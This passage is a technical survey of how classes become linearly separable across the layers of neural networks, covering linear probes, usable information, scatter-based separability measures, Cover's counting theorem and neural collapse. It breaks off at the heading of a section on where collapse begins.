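# How classes and concepts become linearly separable across the layers of a neural network

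## What it means for classes to become more separable from layer to layer

A neural network turns its input into an output in stages called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before it, multiplies the list by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each entry and then usually applies a simple nonlinear function. The most common is ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. The resulting list, or vector, is that layer's representation of the input. A list of 100 numbers is a point in a space of 100 dimensions, so each layer represents a collection of photographs as a different cloud of points. Language models work in much the same way, except that each layer produces one vector for every token, which is a word or a piece of one.

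Suppose the inputs fall into classes, such as cats and dogs or favourable and unfavourable film reviews. Two classes are linearly separable at a layer if there is a flat boundary with all the points of one class on one side and all the points of the other class on the opposite side. The boundary is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three, and a hyperplane in more than three.

Most of the research has focused on two patterns. In many image classifiers, the classes become easier to separate at each successive layer. Alain and Bengio (2016) reported this from an early experiment in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, and He and Su (2023) later found in *A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning* that one measure of the overlap between classes shrinks by nearly the same factor at each layer. In many language models, though, a concept is easiest to separate from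 its opposite in the middle of the network. Comparing the two patterns requires defining "easier to separate", because researchers measure it in several ways that don't always agree.

### Two rings and a linear probe

If one class of points in a plane forms a circle of radius 1 and another forms a circle of radius 2 around the same centre, no line can separate them. A separating line would have the whole inner circle on one side, and therefore also the centre, which is midway between opposite points of that circle. But the centre is also midway between opposite points of the outer circle, so it would have to be on the other side as well.

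If a layer keeps the two coordinates x₁ and x₂ and adds a third, the squared radius x₁² + x₂², the inner ring sits at height 1 and the outer ring at height 4, so a plane at height 2.5 separates them. In the original two coordinates, that boundary is a circle of radius about 1.58. *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units* (Cover, 1964) generalizes this to any family of curved surfaces whose equation is linear in its adjustable coefficients, such as spheres or polynomial surfaces of a fixed degree. Adding the right coordinates turns these surfaces into flat boundaries.

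Most networks don't compute squares, but ReLU units can also separate the rings. Four units that output ReLU(x₁), ReLU(−x₁), ReLU(x₂) and ReLU(−x₂) add up to |x₁| + |x₂|. This sum ranges from 1 to 1.41 on the inner ring and from 2 to 2.83 on the outer one, so a flat boundary at 1.7 separates them. A layer with no nonlinear function could not make the rings separable, because a flat boundary after a linear map corresponds to a flat boundary before it.

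Researchers usually test a layer of a real network with a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on the layer's representations while the network itself stays frozen. For a representation h, the probe computes softmax(Wh + b), where the matrix W and the vector b are the probe's weights and softmax converts the scores Wh + b into class probabilities. Training adjusts W and b to minimise the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the probe gives to the correct class. This problem is convex, so training can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network, because they take readings without changing it.

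The last layer of a classifier is a linear classifier of this form, which is why ordinary training makes the final representation separable. The training objective does not require classes to be separable in the intermediate layers, so any separability there is a by-product, as Alain and Bengio point out.

### Less information, easier to read

There is an apparent puzzle in all this. Mutual information, written I(X; Y), measures in bits how much knowing X reduces the uncertainty about Y. The data processing inequality applies to chains X → Y → Z in which Z depends on X only by way of Y, and it states that

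I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y).

Linear probes predict the label more accurately from a classifier's later layers, even though those layers can't contain more information about the label than the earlier layers or the image. The information can't increase because the first layer is computed from the image and each later layer from the one before it.

A representation can contain less information and still be easier to read. Alain and Bengio illustrate this by comparing a photograph of a lion with a hexadecimal dump of the image file. The dump contains more information, but only the photograph would help a person in the savannah. Similarly, a layer may discard the lighting and background, losing much of the information about the input, while putting the rest into a form in which a flat boundary can separate the classes.

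A network doesn't have to discard information about its input to make the classes more separable. In *i-RevNet*, Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018) built an image classifier from invertible layers, so that one can recover the input exactly from any representation before the final projection onto the classes. The classes still contracted and separated progressively with depth. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, one version had an error rate of 24.7%, equal to that of a conventional network of similar depth, but it used about seven times as many parameters. A version with roughly as many parameters as the conventional network had an error rate of 26.7%.

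*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that a standard decoder-only transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, almost surely maps different prompts to different final states of the last token. The proof assumes smooth activation functions, random initial weights from a continuous distribution and a finite number of gradient-descent steps. It doesn't cover weights rounded to low precision, and there are exceptions, such as a model in which someone has given two vocabulary items the same starting vector. Billions of comparisons on six models found no two prompts with the same final state. Where the theorem holds, the data processing inequality is an equality for anything the prompt determines, so if a concept gets harder to read near the end of the model, the information is still there in principle, although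 it may sit in differences too small or too tangled for a linear probe to use.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turned the distinction into a definition. Choose a set V of predictors, meaning the functions f that the reader of a representation may use. Then define

H_V(Y | X) = the smallest average of −log f[x](y) that any f in V achieves,

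I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X),

where ∅ stands for no input at all. The second quantity is the usable information from X to Y: how much X improves the best prediction of Y by a reader who is limited to V. (The definition also requires that a reader may ignore X, which guarantees that usable information is never negative.) If V contains every possible function, usable information is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller V the two can come far apart. An encrypted message has full mutual information with its contents and almost no usable information for anyone without the key, and decryption raises the usable information from near zero.

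With equally many points on each ring, the label carries one bit. The raw coordinates determine the label, so the mutual information is one bit both before and after the layer. Now let V be the linear probes. On the raw coordinates, a probe with weights w does no better than one with weights −w, and because the loss is convex, weights of zero are best. The probe then predicts 50% for every point, so the usable information is zero. Once the squared radius is available as a coordinate, the usable information is one bit.

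Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data processing inequality. The wording in *Data Checklist* (2024) seems better. It says that a feature creates no new information and only makes existing information more usable, so the inequality still holds for mutual information.

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) made the link with probes explicit in *Conditional probing*. A linear probe's cross-entropy can be used to estimate usable information, with V the set of linear probes. They note that a code giving every sentence its own integer has the same mutual information with any property of the sentence as a good language model's representation, but is of little practical use. They also measured ELMo, a 2018 language model with a word-embedding layer and two layers above it. For the grammatical relation between a word and the word that governs it, the first upper layer gave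 0.99 bits more than the embedding layer and the second gave 0.81 bits more, so usable information can fall with depth. For parts of speech, the gains were 0.20 and 0.16 bits, but they became 0.22 and 0.20 when the probe also received the word embedding. Half of the apparent decline from the first upper layer to the second was therefore in information the embedding already supplied, which suggests how much a layer-by-layer curve can depend on the method of measurement.

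### Scatter within and between classes

A probe's result depends on where the best boundary falls. Other measures skip the boundary and compare how widely each class spreads with how far apart the classes lie. Write xₖᵢ for the representation of example i in class k, x̄ₖ for the mean of that class, x̄ for the mean of all n examples, and nₖ for the size of class k. The within-class and between-class scatter matrices, in He and Su's notation, are

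SSw = (1/n) Σₖ Σᵢ (xₖᵢ − x̄ₖ)(xₖᵢ − x̄ₖ)ᵀ

SSb = (1/n) Σₖ nₖ (x̄ₖ − x̄)(x̄ₖ − x̄)ᵀ.

Their trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, is the total variance within classes in the one case and between class means in the other. He and Su define the separation fuzziness as

D = Tr(SSw SSb⁺),

and a lower D means better separated classes. The superscript ⁺ marks the Moore–Penrose pseudo-inverse. An ordinary inverse usually doesn't exist, because K class means differ along at most K − 1 directions and a layer generally has many more dimensions than that. The pseudo-inverse inverts SSb along the directions in which the means differ and is zero along all others. One can therefore read D as a sum over the principal directions of the class means, with each term being the variance within classes along that direction divided by the variance between classes along it. With ten classes there are at most nine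 terms.

The trace ratio, Tr(SSw) / Tr(SSb), is simpler. *Spring-block theory of feature learning in deep neural networks* (Shi, Pan and Dokmanić, 2024) uses its logarithm and also calls it D. This can be confusing because the two quantities called D can behave quite differently.

D, the ratio of within-class to between-class variance, can fall even when a linear probe already classifies every point correctly. For example, if class one has points at 0.5 and 1.5 and class two has points at −0.5 and −1.5, the class means are 1 and −1, so the between-class variance is 1. Every point lies 0.5 from its class mean, so the within-class variance is 0.25, and D = 0.25. Halving the spread within each class moves the points to ±0.75 and ±1.25 and lowers D to 0.0625. A probe with its boundary at zero has perfect accuracy both before and after this change. Its best attainable cross-entropy doesn't change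 either, because scaling up its weights brings the cross-entropy arbitrarily close to zero in both cases.

Suppose each of the original four points is replaced with two copies, at heights 2 and −2 on a new second axis. Each class then has variance 4 along that axis, and the class means don't differ there. D is therefore still 0.25, but the trace ratio rises from 0.25 to (0.25 + 4)/1 = 4.25. A layer that halves the coordinates on the second axis cuts the variance there to 1 and the trace ratio to 1.25, but leaves D unchanged. Judged by the trace ratio, that layer made the classes much more separable, even though D and a probe would show no improvement.

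He and Su remark that D is "roughly unchanged" by linear transformations. It is exactly unchanged by rotations and uniform scaling, but some other invertible linear maps change it. One example is a shear that adds each point's second coordinate to its first. Applied to the eight points with variance 4 on the second axis, this shear leaves the class means at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) but raises both the variance along the line between them and D to 4.25. A linear probe can undo the shear with its own weights, so it still classifies every point correctly.

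The probe and the scatter measures can rank two layers in opposite orders, because a probe's accuracy depends only on which side of a boundary each point lies, while D averages squared distances from the class means. Suppose that at layer A, class one has nine points at 0.1 and one at 10, and class two is the mirror image. A boundary at 0 separates the classes perfectly, but the distant points raise D to about 7.4. At layer B, class one has nine points at 1 and one at −1, and class two is again the mirror image. D is only about 0.56, but no boundary classifies more than 90% of the points correctly.

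| Points | Best probe accuracy | D | Trace ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four points on a line | 100% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Same, spread within classes halved | 100% | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| Four points plus a second axis of variance 4 | 100% | 0.25 | 4.25 |
| Same, second axis halved | 100% | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Second axis of variance 4, then sheared | 100% | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Layer A (distant outliers) | 100% | 7.4 | 7.4 |
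| Layer B (one point in ten on the wrong side) | 90% | 0.56 | 0.56 |

### How many dimensions, and whose data

Separability also depends on something that has nothing to do with what a network has learned: the number of dimensions. N points allow 2ᴺ ways of assigning them to two classes. Cover asked how many of these assignments a flat boundary can realise when the points are in general position, meaning that they have no special alignments such as three on a line in the plane. If the boundary has d adjustable weights, counting the constant offset as one of them, the answer is

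C(N, d) = 2 × [C(N−1 choose 0) + C(N−1 choose 1) + … + C(N−1 choose d−1)],

where "C(m choose i)" is the ordinary binomial coefficient.

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof that adds one new point to N existing ones. If an existing assignment has a separating boundary that passes through the new point, shifting the boundary slightly can put the point on either side, so the assignment extends to two assignments of the N+1 points. Otherwise, it extends to only one. Requiring the boundary to pass through a given point removes one degree of freedom, so exactly C(N, d−1) assignments extend to two. Hence C(N+1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d−1), and repeated substitution gives the sum.

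Four points can be assigned to two classes in 16 ways. A linear boundary can separate 8 of these assignments when the points lie on a line (d = 2), 14 in a plane (d = 3), and all 16 in three dimensions (d = 4). If the points in the plane are the corners of a square, the two inseparable assignments put diagonally opposite corners in the same class. More generally, every assignment of N points is separable when N ≤ d, and exactly half are when N = 2d. For large d, the separable fraction drops abruptly from nearly one to nearly zero near N = 2d, so Cover put the capacity of a linear boundary at two points per weight.

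Real representations cluster and are far from random, so the count is a reference point rather than a prediction. He and Su's standard experiment has 1,000 training images and layers of width 100, which gives a boundary 101 weights and a capacity of about 202 points. An arbitrary two-way labelling of 1,000 points in general position would have practically no chance of being separable there, so separation in those layers has to come from some real relation between the representations and the labels. But the early layers of Inception v3, a large image classifier, output a few million numbers per image, as Alain and Bengio note, and a probe with that many inputs could fit even meaningless labels on a training set with fewer images than inputs. Their remedies were to keep a fixed random subset of the features or to average over image positions. Comparing layers of different widths raises the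 same problem, since the wider layer has an advantage even before training.

A boundary that separates the training points may also misclassify new ones. Cover called a new point ambiguous if two boundaries that both separate the training points can put it in different classes. With four training points in general position in the plane, a fifth is ambiguous for 8 of the 14 linearly separable ways to assign the four to two classes. Having many more training points than weights reduces this ambiguity. Similarly, Xu and colleagues' bound on the error in estimating usable information grows with the complexity of V and, for suitably bounded linear predictors, shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size.

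Measuring separability with a probe involves two training sets, the probe's and the network's. The probe should be scored on examples it wasn't fitted to, which is why Alain and Bengio regard the validation loss as more meaningful than the training loss. But holding examples back from the probe doesn't help if the network has already fitted them. Scatter measures have no probe to overfit, yet the network's own overfitting can still affect them. He and Su compute D on the network's training images, which training encourages the network to pull towards their class means. They found the same decline from layer to layer on test images, though it was less clear.

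## Alain and Bengio's linear probes on image classifiers

Alain and Bengio fitted linear probes to a small network for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in ten classes, and to two large ImageNet classifiers, ResNet-50 and Inception v3. Researchers can train the probes alongside the network, blocking the probes' gradients from reaching the network's weights, or after the network is trained. Training them afterward is faster if the network's representations are first saved to disk. With ResNet-50, Alain and Bengio could run about 100 examples per second through the network but read saved representations for about 6,000 per second.

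### Probe errors on MNIST and ImageNet

The MNIST network has two convolutional layers followed by two fully connected layers, the second of which is the classifier. A convolutional layer slides small filters across an image, and each filter produces a grid of numbers called a channel. Pooling replaces each small patch of a channel with a single number. Alain and Bengio placed probes before and after every convolution, activation function and pooling step.

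While the network's weights were still random, the probes' test error already fell from 8% to 2% across the layers, with the biggest drop at the first ReLU. After training, the error fell from each probe to the next, except for a slight rise just before the activation function of the first fully connected layer.

That exception is less puzzling than the rest of the curve because it occurs at a linear map, where the best possible linear probe cannot improve. But the second convolution is also a linear map until its activation function, and the error fell across that linear step. Since the best boundary can't have improved there, a probe trained on limited data must have come closer to it.

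ResNet-50 consists mostly of residual blocks, each of which adds a correction r(x) to its input x and passes on the sum. Alain and Bengio put a probe after each of the 16 additions in a pretrained copy. To keep the probes small, they pooled each channel over all image positions into one number. Random guessing among 1,000 classes gives an error of 0.999.

| Position in ResNet-50 | Channels | Probe error on validation images, block by block |
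|---|---|---|
| Input | 3 | 0.99 |
| Blocks 1–3 | 256 | 0.94, 0.89, 0.88 |
| Blocks 4–7 | 512 | 0.87, 0.82, 0.79, 0.76 |
| Blocks 8–13 | 1,024 | 0.77, 0.69, 0.67, 0.62, 0.57, 0.51 |
| Blocks 14–16 | 2,048 | 0.41, 0.39, 0.31 |

The error fell at every block except the eighth, where it rose by 0.01. It fell by 0.17 from the first block to the eighth, and by another 0.46 from the eighth to the last.

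Alain and Bengio trained Inception v3 for about two weeks and gave each of 17 probes a fixed random subset of 1,000 features. The probes' error again fell almost without exception from the input to the output. They concede that the subsets weren't entirely fair, because a layer with 4,000 features kept a quarter of them while one with 426,320 kept about 0.2%. But 13 of the 17 positions had more than 100,000 features, so most of the comparisons are between layers that kept less than 1%. Inception v3 also has a second classifier on a side branch to help training, and probe error was slightly lower on this branch than on the main one.

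### Separability as a by-product of training

If the earlier layers become linearly separable only because training requires it of the last layer, it isn't clear why separability should improve so regularly from layer to layer. A network could in principle separate the classes only in its last few layers. Alain and Bengio see a "greedy" aspect in the progression, as if each layer made the classes as separable as it could, and they think the regularity deserves deeper investigation.

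One of Alain and Bengio's experiments shows that linear separability doesn't always increase with depth. They built a deliberately bad MNIST classifier with 128 fully connected layers, too deep to train normally, and added a connection that carried the input past the first half. The network then trained successfully, and its loss would not have revealed a problem. But the probes showed that no useful signal was passing through the first 64 layers, even though their weights weren't zero.

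*Greedy Layerwise Learning Can Scale to ImageNet* (2018) describes networks trained one layer at a time, each layer with its own classifier, so that separability is an explicit aim at every layer. Linear classifiers using 500 features from each layer of one such network did progressively better at successive layers, much as they do for networks trained in the ordinary way. The test was on Caltech-101, a set of photographs in 101 classes. Ordinary training therefore seems to produce roughly the same progression as training each layer for separability.

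### Pooling, width and random features

Some of the decline in probe error could come from how Alain and Bengio pooled the features, which affects the start of the ResNet-50 curve most. If they pooled the input like every other layer, its probe received only three numbers, the pooled red, green and blue values of the picture, and an error of 0.99 was almost guaranteed. Pooling also hides anything that a layer encodes by position, so a later block could lower the error just by moving information from the spatial arrangement of a channel's activations into their overall level.

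The number of channels rises eightfold between the first block and the last, which favours the later probes. But within each group of blocks in the table, the number of channels and the number of image positions stay fixed, and 0.53 of the 0.63 fall in error from block 1 to block 16 took place within these groups. Only 0.10 came at the three steps where the number of channels doubled. The extra channels may have helped at the last of these steps, where the error fell from 0.51 to 0.41, but they can't account for most of the trend. *Greedy Layerwise Learning Can Scale to ImageNet* found a similar trend when it compared only models of the same size.

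Random features explain a good deal on MNIST and much less on harder images. *Towards Understanding the Invertibility of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) compares random and learned filters on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. It reports the best network found at each depth, with a trained classifier on top in every case:

| Convolutional layers | Accuracy with random filters | Accuracy with learned filters |
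|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.5% | 68.1% |
| 2 | 74.6% | 83.3% |
| 3 | 74.8% | 89.3% |

A single random layer is nearly as good as a learned one, but the third random layer adds almost nothing. *Learning from Randomly Initialized Neural Network Features* (2022) reports a similar limit for fully connected networks, whose random features improved slightly with width but not with depth. When the random layer had no nonlinear function, a linear classifier did no better on its output than on the raw input, however wide the layer was.

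Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, left the first few layers of an ImageNet classifier at their random starting weights. Performance fell quickly with one or two random layers and was near chance with three or more. So random features could account for some of the early improvement across the layers of an ImageNet classifier, but hardly for improvement that continues over 16 blocks.

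### What a probe can learn by itself

A probe is a trained classifier, so its accuracy may come partly from its own learning and not only from the representation. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for language models. For the task of labelling each word with one of 45 parts of speech, they built a control task that gives every distinct word a random label, which stays the same wherever the word appears. Grammar doesn't help predict these labels, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its label. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

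On the first of ELMo's two upper layers, a linear probe predicted 97.2% of the real labels and 71.2% of the random ones correctly, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. The second probe's 0.1-point advantage on the real labels is weak evidence about ELMo, because that probe could memorise nearly all of the random labels.

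Selectivity can also rank layers differently from accuracy. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second upper layer than on the first (96.6% against 97.2%) but more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer because it is nearer the word embeddings, and that the probe uses word identity as a shortcut to the part of speech. This fits the later conditional-probing result of Hewitt and colleagues, in which the embedding accounted for half of the apparent decline between the same two layers.

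*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on a control task. Random labels still depend on which word is present, and the representation may encode that very well. If the probe were solely responsible, it should succeed on any representation. Hewitt and Liang's own figures support the objection. The same linear probe scored 75.7% on the control task with an untrained network above ELMo's word embeddings, 71.2% on the first trained layer and 65.2% on the second. Selectivity therefore partly measures how hard it is to recover a word's identity from a layer, which isn't the same as how well the layer represents grammar. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how short a code for the labels can be given the representation, which reflects the effort needed to extract the labels as well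 as the probe's final accuracy.

Researchers still use control tasks, usually adapting the random labels to the shortcut they are concerned about. *Refit the Probe* (2026) trained control probes at every layer of small sequence models, and their accuracy stayed at the baseline throughout. In a task about whether a count is odd or even, control probes averaged between 49.8% and 50.2%, while the real probes reached at least 99.97%. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) considers whether a probe might detect only a state's position in a chain of reasoning, so one of its controls gives all states at the same position the same random label.

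Image classifiers have no exact counterpart to the random word labels, because a photograph doesn't recur the way a word does. A probe can memorise random labels for its training photographs, but this won't help it label new ones. Alain and Bengio measured their MNIST and ResNet-50 errors on held-out images, so memorisation by the probes can't explain the low errors in the later layers. A shortcut could still explain them, for instance if the background colour predicts the class.

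### Distances between classes

Other researchers measured the arrangement of the points directly, without fitting a boundary. Schilling, Metzner and colleagues (2019), in *How deep is deep enough?*, introduced the general discrimination value, or GDV. They first rescale every coordinate to have a standard deviation of ½. Then, in a layer with m dimensions,

GDV = (average distance within classes − average distance between classes) / √m.

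They average the first distance over the classes and the second over all pairs of classes. The GDV is about 0 when the labels are random and −1 for well-separated clusters, so lower values mean better separation.

The GDV behaves differently from both He and Su's D and the trace ratio. For the four points at ±0.5 and ±1.5 in the previous section, the GDV is −0.45. Adding the second axis, on which the classes do not differ, weakens it to −0.20, while D stays the same. Halving the coordinates on that axis then changes the trace ratio but not the GDV, because the GDV's rescaling undoes the halving.

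Schilling and colleagues trained fully connected networks with 15 layers. On MNIST the GDV began to fall at once. On fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of pictures of clothes, it took about two layers to start falling, and on CIFAR-10 about five, during which it stayed level or rose. Once it started falling, the GDV dropped rapidly for about five layers on all three datasets, to about −0.4 on MNIST, −0.3 on fashion-MNIST and only −0.1 on CIFAR-10. Schilling and colleagues suggest that complex images need some preparatory transformations that mix the classes before later layers can separate them. They also trained CIFAR-10 networks with 3, 7, 11 and 15 layers, and the GDV followed the same curve in all four, with the shorter networks stopping earlier on it.

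Schilling and colleagues also studied deep belief networks, in which each layer learns to model the activity of the layer below without labels. On MNIST the GDV fell for about 30 layers, then slowly rose. It fell more steeply for the easily distinguished digits 0, 1 and 6 than for 4, 7 and 9. The networks had no classification loss, so the separation can't be a by-product of one. Schilling and colleagues think it may come from a tendency to compress the data, which brings similar images together. They speculate that beyond layer 30 the network overgeneralises and merges classes that earlier layers had kept apart.

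They prefer the GDV to classification accuracy partly because they think adding and training a classifier at a hidden layer distorts the network. That objection doesn't apply to a probe trained on a frozen network.

Waagen, Rainey and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing Inter-Layer Functional Mappings of Deep Learning Models*, asked whether each layer's contribution was large enough to be statistically significant. For every pair of classes they connected all the points into a minimal spanning tree, the network of links with the smallest total length that joins every point. If each class has n points and S of the links join points of different classes, their statistic is

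H = 1 − S/n.

H is near 0 when the classes are thoroughly mixed and near 1 when they are well separated. Ten classes give 45 pairs, and the test is whether the average H over these pairs rises from a layer's input to its output.

They trained five copies of a small network, with four convolutional and two fully connected layers, for each of three tasks: MNIST, CIFAR-10, and CIFAR-10 with randomly shuffled labels. Before training, H hardly changed from layer to layer, except at the last fully connected layer, where the compression from 512 dimensions to 10 usually changed it significantly. With the real labels of MNIST and CIFAR-10, H got worse at that layer. This contrasts with the random networks that made linear classification easier. Random layers can make classes easier to separate with a flat boundary and yet leave each image with much the same neighbours. Schilling and colleagues found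 something similar in artificial data, where random linear maps followed by a logistic function made the GDV slightly worse on average.

After training, the last fully connected layer produced a significant gain on the training images in all 15 networks. For each task, no convolution did so in more than one of the five networks. But by the third convolution, all five CIFAR-10 networks with real labels separated the classes significantly better than the same layer had before training, by 0.10 to 0.17. The pairs of classes also differ greatly, with H between 0.05 and 0.8 on the raw CIFAR-10 images, which makes a small gain shared across pairs hard to detect. Most likely, several modest improvements accumulate, followed by a large one at the end.

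Part of the large increase in H comes from overfitting. In the CIFAR-10 networks trained with real labels, the last fully connected layer raised H by 0.15 to 0.29 on training images but only by 0.06 to 0.12 on validation images. With shuffled labels, which had no real relation to the images, the two fully connected layers raised H from near 0 to near 1 on training images but did not raise it consistently on validation images. Waagen and colleagues could therefore identify the layers in which the network was memorising.

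### Classes that stay mixed until late

Alain and Bengio ended by suggesting an experiment: train a network in a way that discourages some of its layers from being useful to a linear classifier, and see whether it suffers. Frosst, Papernot and Hinton (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving Representations with the Soft Nearest Neighbor Loss*, did something close to this. Imagine picking a neighbour of each point at random, with nearby points much likelier than distant ones. Their measure of how entangled the classes are is the average of −log p, where p is the probability of picking a neighbour of the same class:

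p = Σⱼ exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²/T) / Σₖ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖²/T).

The upper sum runs over the other points in the same class as point i, the lower sum over all other points, and T sets how quickly the probability drops with distance. They choose the T that gives the lowest value.

In a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the classes remained highly entangled in the first three groups of blocks throughout training and became less entangled only in the last group. Within that group, entanglement fell at first in every layer, then rose again in all but the final one. Frosst and colleagues infer that the lower layers were learning features that several classes share. On MNIST, by contrast, entanglement fell during training at every layer, probably because the digits are already fairly distinct as raw images.

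Frosst and colleagues then changed the training objective to reward entanglement in the hidden layers while still requiring correct classification at the end. Average test accuracy rose slightly, from 98.82% to 99.16% on MNIST, from 90.25% to 91.06% on fashion-MNIST and from 89.71% to 89.90% on CIFAR-10. A separate search on CIFAR-10, which could either reward or penalise entanglement, settled on a strong reward. A classifier evidently does not need progressive separation by this measure in its hidden layers. It may still need progressive linear separability, which these results do not test because the measure is based on neighbouring points.

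Suppose one class lies at (0, 0), (2, 0), (4, 0) and so on, and the other at (0, 1), (2, 1), (4, 1) and so on. Every point's nearest neighbour belongs to the other class, but the horizontal line at height 0.5 separates the classes perfectly. A linear probe can therefore classify accurately from a layer where the classes are badly entangled.

The same distinction matters for early evidence against gradual separation. In *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks*, Doimo, Ansuini and colleagues (2020) studied ResNet-152, a deeper relative of ResNet-50, on 90,000 ImageNet training images from 300 classes. For each image, they found the 30 nearest neighbours at a given layer and calculated the fraction that belonged to the same class. This fraction was still only 0.10 at layer 142, then rose to 0.72 over about the next ten layers. In other ResNets and in VGG networks, an older convolutional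 design, it also changed little through most of the network and rose sharply near the end.

Doimo and colleagues also looked for peaks in the density of the points, regions where many images lie close together. The raw images formed two main peaks, roughly light pictures and dark ones, which had disappeared by layer 34. Two new peaks had emerged by layer 97, one mostly of animals and the other mostly of manufactured objects, and at layer 142 these still contained 97% of the images. They then broke up, with peaks for groups such as spiders, certain dogs and four-wheeled vehicles at layer 145 and approximately one peak per class by layer 152. The researchers compare this with nucleation, the process by which an ordered phase suddenly forms in a liquid.

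How sudden the transition looks depends on the data and the measure. With ResNet-152 on MNIST, the fraction of same-class neighbours was already 0.78 in the raw images, and on CIFAR-10 the rise was smoother than on ImageNet. Counting 300 neighbours instead of 30 made the transition less sharp. By linear CKA, which compares the broad similarity structure of two layers, ResNet-152's representations became steadily more like its output from the early layers onwards.

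Alain and Bengio's ResNet-50 results can be roughly compared with those for ResNet-152 at the end of the second-to-last group of blocks, which is block 13 in ResNet-50 and layer 142 in ResNet-152. At block 13, the linear probe had an error of 0.51, so it assigned about half of the validation images to the correct one of 1,000 classes. In ResNet-152, only a tenth of an image's neighbours at layer 142 shared its class. The networks and the sets of images differ, but a gap this large suggests that classes can become linearly separable well before they form clusters.

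## Collapse of classes in the intermediate layers

In many image classifiers, the clusters in the last hidden layer tighten during training until each class is almost a single point. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) named this neural collapse in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*. They trained 480 networks of three designs (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on seven image datasets and examined the network with the lowest test error for each of the 21 pairings of design and dataset. The collapse continued long after the training error had reached roughly zero. In this stage, which they call the terminal phase of training, the loss keeps falling and the representations keep changing.

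Papyan and colleagues measured collapse only in the last hidden layer. Later researchers asked how many earlier layers also collapse, and therefore how early in the network the classes become separated.

### The four properties

Suppose there are K classes of equal size, and let M be the matrix whose columns are the centred class means x̄ₖ − x̄. As training continues, four things happen in the last hidden layer:

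1. The variation within classes vanishes: SSw → 0.
2. The class means become evenly spaced. The lengths ‖x̄ₖ − x̄‖ become equal, and the cosine of the angle between any two centred means tends to −1/(K − 1).
3. The classifier's weights become proportional to the centred class means: W/‖W‖ → Mᵀ/‖M‖, where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.
4. The network's decision becomes the nearest-class-mean rule. The class with the highest score wₖ·h + bₖ is the one whose mean x̄ₖ is closest to h.

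The class means in the second property form a simplex. Two means lie on opposite sides of the overall mean, three form an equilateral triangle, and four form a regular tetrahedron. With ten classes, the angle between any two centred means is about 96°. No wider common angle is possible. The sum of K unit vectors at a common angle θ has squared length K + K(K − 1) cos θ, which can't be negative, so cos θ can't be lower than −1/(K − 1).

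SSw would also approach zero if all the representations merely shrank, so Papyan and colleagues track Tr(SSw SSb⁺)/K, which is He and Su's D divided by the number of classes.

The third and fourth properties follow from the first two if the classifier is the best one for the representations it receives. For squared-error loss, the best weights are W = (1/K) Mᵀ(SSw + SSb)⁺. Once SSw is zero, only SSb = MMᵀ/K remains, and W becomes Mᵀ(MMᵀ)⁺, the pseudo-inverse of M. Because the means form a simplex, M has one zero singular value and the rest are equal, so its pseudo-inverse is proportional to its transpose, which is the third property. The scores then rank the classes by (x̄ₖ − x̄)·(h − x̄), and since the centred means have equal lengths, the class with the nearest mean scores highest, which is the fourth property. Papyan and colleagues prove the same for the classifier that gradient descent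 approaches under cross-entropy. An intermediate layer has no classifier of its own, so the tightness of its classes, the spacing of their means and the accuracy of the nearest-class-mean rule matter most there.

### Nearest means and flat boundaries

The nearest-class-mean rule is itself a linear classifier. The squared distance from h to a class mean is

‖h − x̄ₖ‖² = ‖h‖² − 2x̄ₖ·h + ‖x̄ₖ‖²,

and ‖h‖² is the same for every class, so the nearest mean is the one with the highest value of 2x̄ₖ·h − ‖x̄ₖ‖². This is a linear score with weights 2x̄ₖ and a constant −‖x̄ₖ‖². Any layer at which the rule classifies every point correctly is therefore linearly separable. If the classes have collapsed to distinct points, the rule can't fail, since every point lies exactly on its own class mean.

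When the class means are evenly spaced and form a simplex, a single linear boundary can separate each class from all the others. After centring, the mean of class k has a positive inner product with x̄ₖ − x̄, while all the other means have a negative one. With more than two classes, collapse alone doesn't guarantee such a boundary. If three classes collapse to −1, 0 and 1 on a line, a linear classifier can still give each class the highest score at its own point, but no single boundary separates the middle class from the other two.

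The converse is false. *On the Implicit Bias Towards Depth Minimization in Deep Neural Networks* (Galanti, Galanti and Ben-Shaul, 2022) gives an example in which two classes are spread evenly over circles of radius 1 centred at (−1, 0) and (1, 0). The nearest-class-mean rule classifies every point correctly except the one where the circles touch, and the vertical line through that point separates the classes. But every point is at distance 1 from its class mean, and D is 0.5.

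Linear separability doesn't guarantee that the nearest-class-mean rule classifies every point correctly. Suppose class one has points at 1 and 9 and class two has two points at −1. The means are 5 and −1, so the point at 1 is nearer to the wrong mean, although a boundary at 0 separates the classes. The rule is therefore a stricter test than a linear probe, and classes may still be linearly separable at a layer where the rule fails.

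### Where collapse begins

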